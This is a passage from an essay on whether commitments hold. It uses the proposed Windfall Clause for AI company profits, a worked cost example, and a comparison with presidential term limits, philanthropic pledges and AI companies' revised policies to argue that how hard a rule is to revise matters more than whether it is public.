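*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donating a large share of any profits so big that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. A company that thinks such profits are unlikely expects to give up little by agreeing, just as a colleague with a small chance of dominating the institute gains by voting for the limit.

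Suppose the world's annual output is $100 trillion. A company promises 1 per cent of its annual profits between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and 20 per cent of anything above that. If it later makes $2 trillion in profit in a year, it owes $9 billion on the first band and $200 billion on the second, or $209 billion in all.

| Chance of a $2 trillion profit | Expected cost of the promise for that year |
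|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.2 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $21 billion |
| Certain | $209 billion |

Companies can easily sign the promise while the cost is low, as at the top of the table, but they will be tempted to break it if the cost rises to the amounts at the bottom. A binding contract would help as long as courts could still make the company pay, but a company earning 2 per cent of the world's output might move its profits elsewhere or influence the government whose courts would hear the case. No leading AI company is known to have signed such a clause, so there is no known record of whether companies would honour one.

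### Publicity, enforcement and the cost of revision

| Commitment | Public from the start? | Could an outsider enforce it? | What it took to revise or break it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential term limits | Yes | Courts in theory, protesters more often in practice | Usually a supermajority, a referendum or both | Held at 194 of 234 deadlines |
| Giving Pledge | Yes | No | Embarrassment | Eight of 22 signers who died had given half |
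| Founders Pledge | The totals are | Yes, as a contract | A breach of contract | Over $2 billion paid, default rate unknown |
| OpenAI's profit cap | Yes | Partly, through officials who oversee charities | Months of talks and a large stake for the nonprofit | Removed after six years |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Yes | No | A new version of the company's own policy | Removed after less than three years |
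| Windfall Clause | It would be | Yes, if a court can reach the company | A breach of contract | Untested |

How hard a commitment was to change fits the results better than whether it was public, because nearly all the commitments were public and their results ranged from mostly kept to abandoned. Anthropic needed nobody else's consent to drop its pledge, whereas a president who wants to stay in office usually needs legislators, judges or voters to cooperate, and some of them refuse. OpenAI's cap falls between these cases, since the company could remove it only by negotiating and giving something in return.

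Opening the institute's votes will therefore probably achieve little if the leader can then change the rule alone. A limit that only the other 99 can lift is more likely to hold, provided they are still free to refuse. But the six commitments differ in almost every other way, so they cannot prove this. The institute, with 100 colleagues and a payroll, is also unlike a country, which has an army, opposition parties and millions of citizens.

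These cases could make promises look either less or more effective than they are. OpenAI and Anthropic attracted attention because they revised their promises, and a company that keeps its promises doesn't make the news. Signers of the Giving Pledge chose to sign, so some would have given the money anyway. George Soros never signed, and Fortune cites a Forbes estimate that he has given away 76 per cent of his wealth, compared with 30 per cent for Buffett.

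This problem affects the term-limit study much less, because the study starts from every deadline rather than from famous evasions. But it probably still understates how often limits deter leaders from trying to stay in office. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to stay but did not try because he knew he would fail, and Versteeg and colleagues rightly do not count him as having made an attempt.

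The study's rules for counting attempts may also exaggerate the power of protest. An informal plan counted as an attempt only if the president had taken concrete steps and the idea had caused unrest. The list of failed attempts therefore includes informal plans that presidents dropped after riots but omits those they dropped after private objections from their own party.
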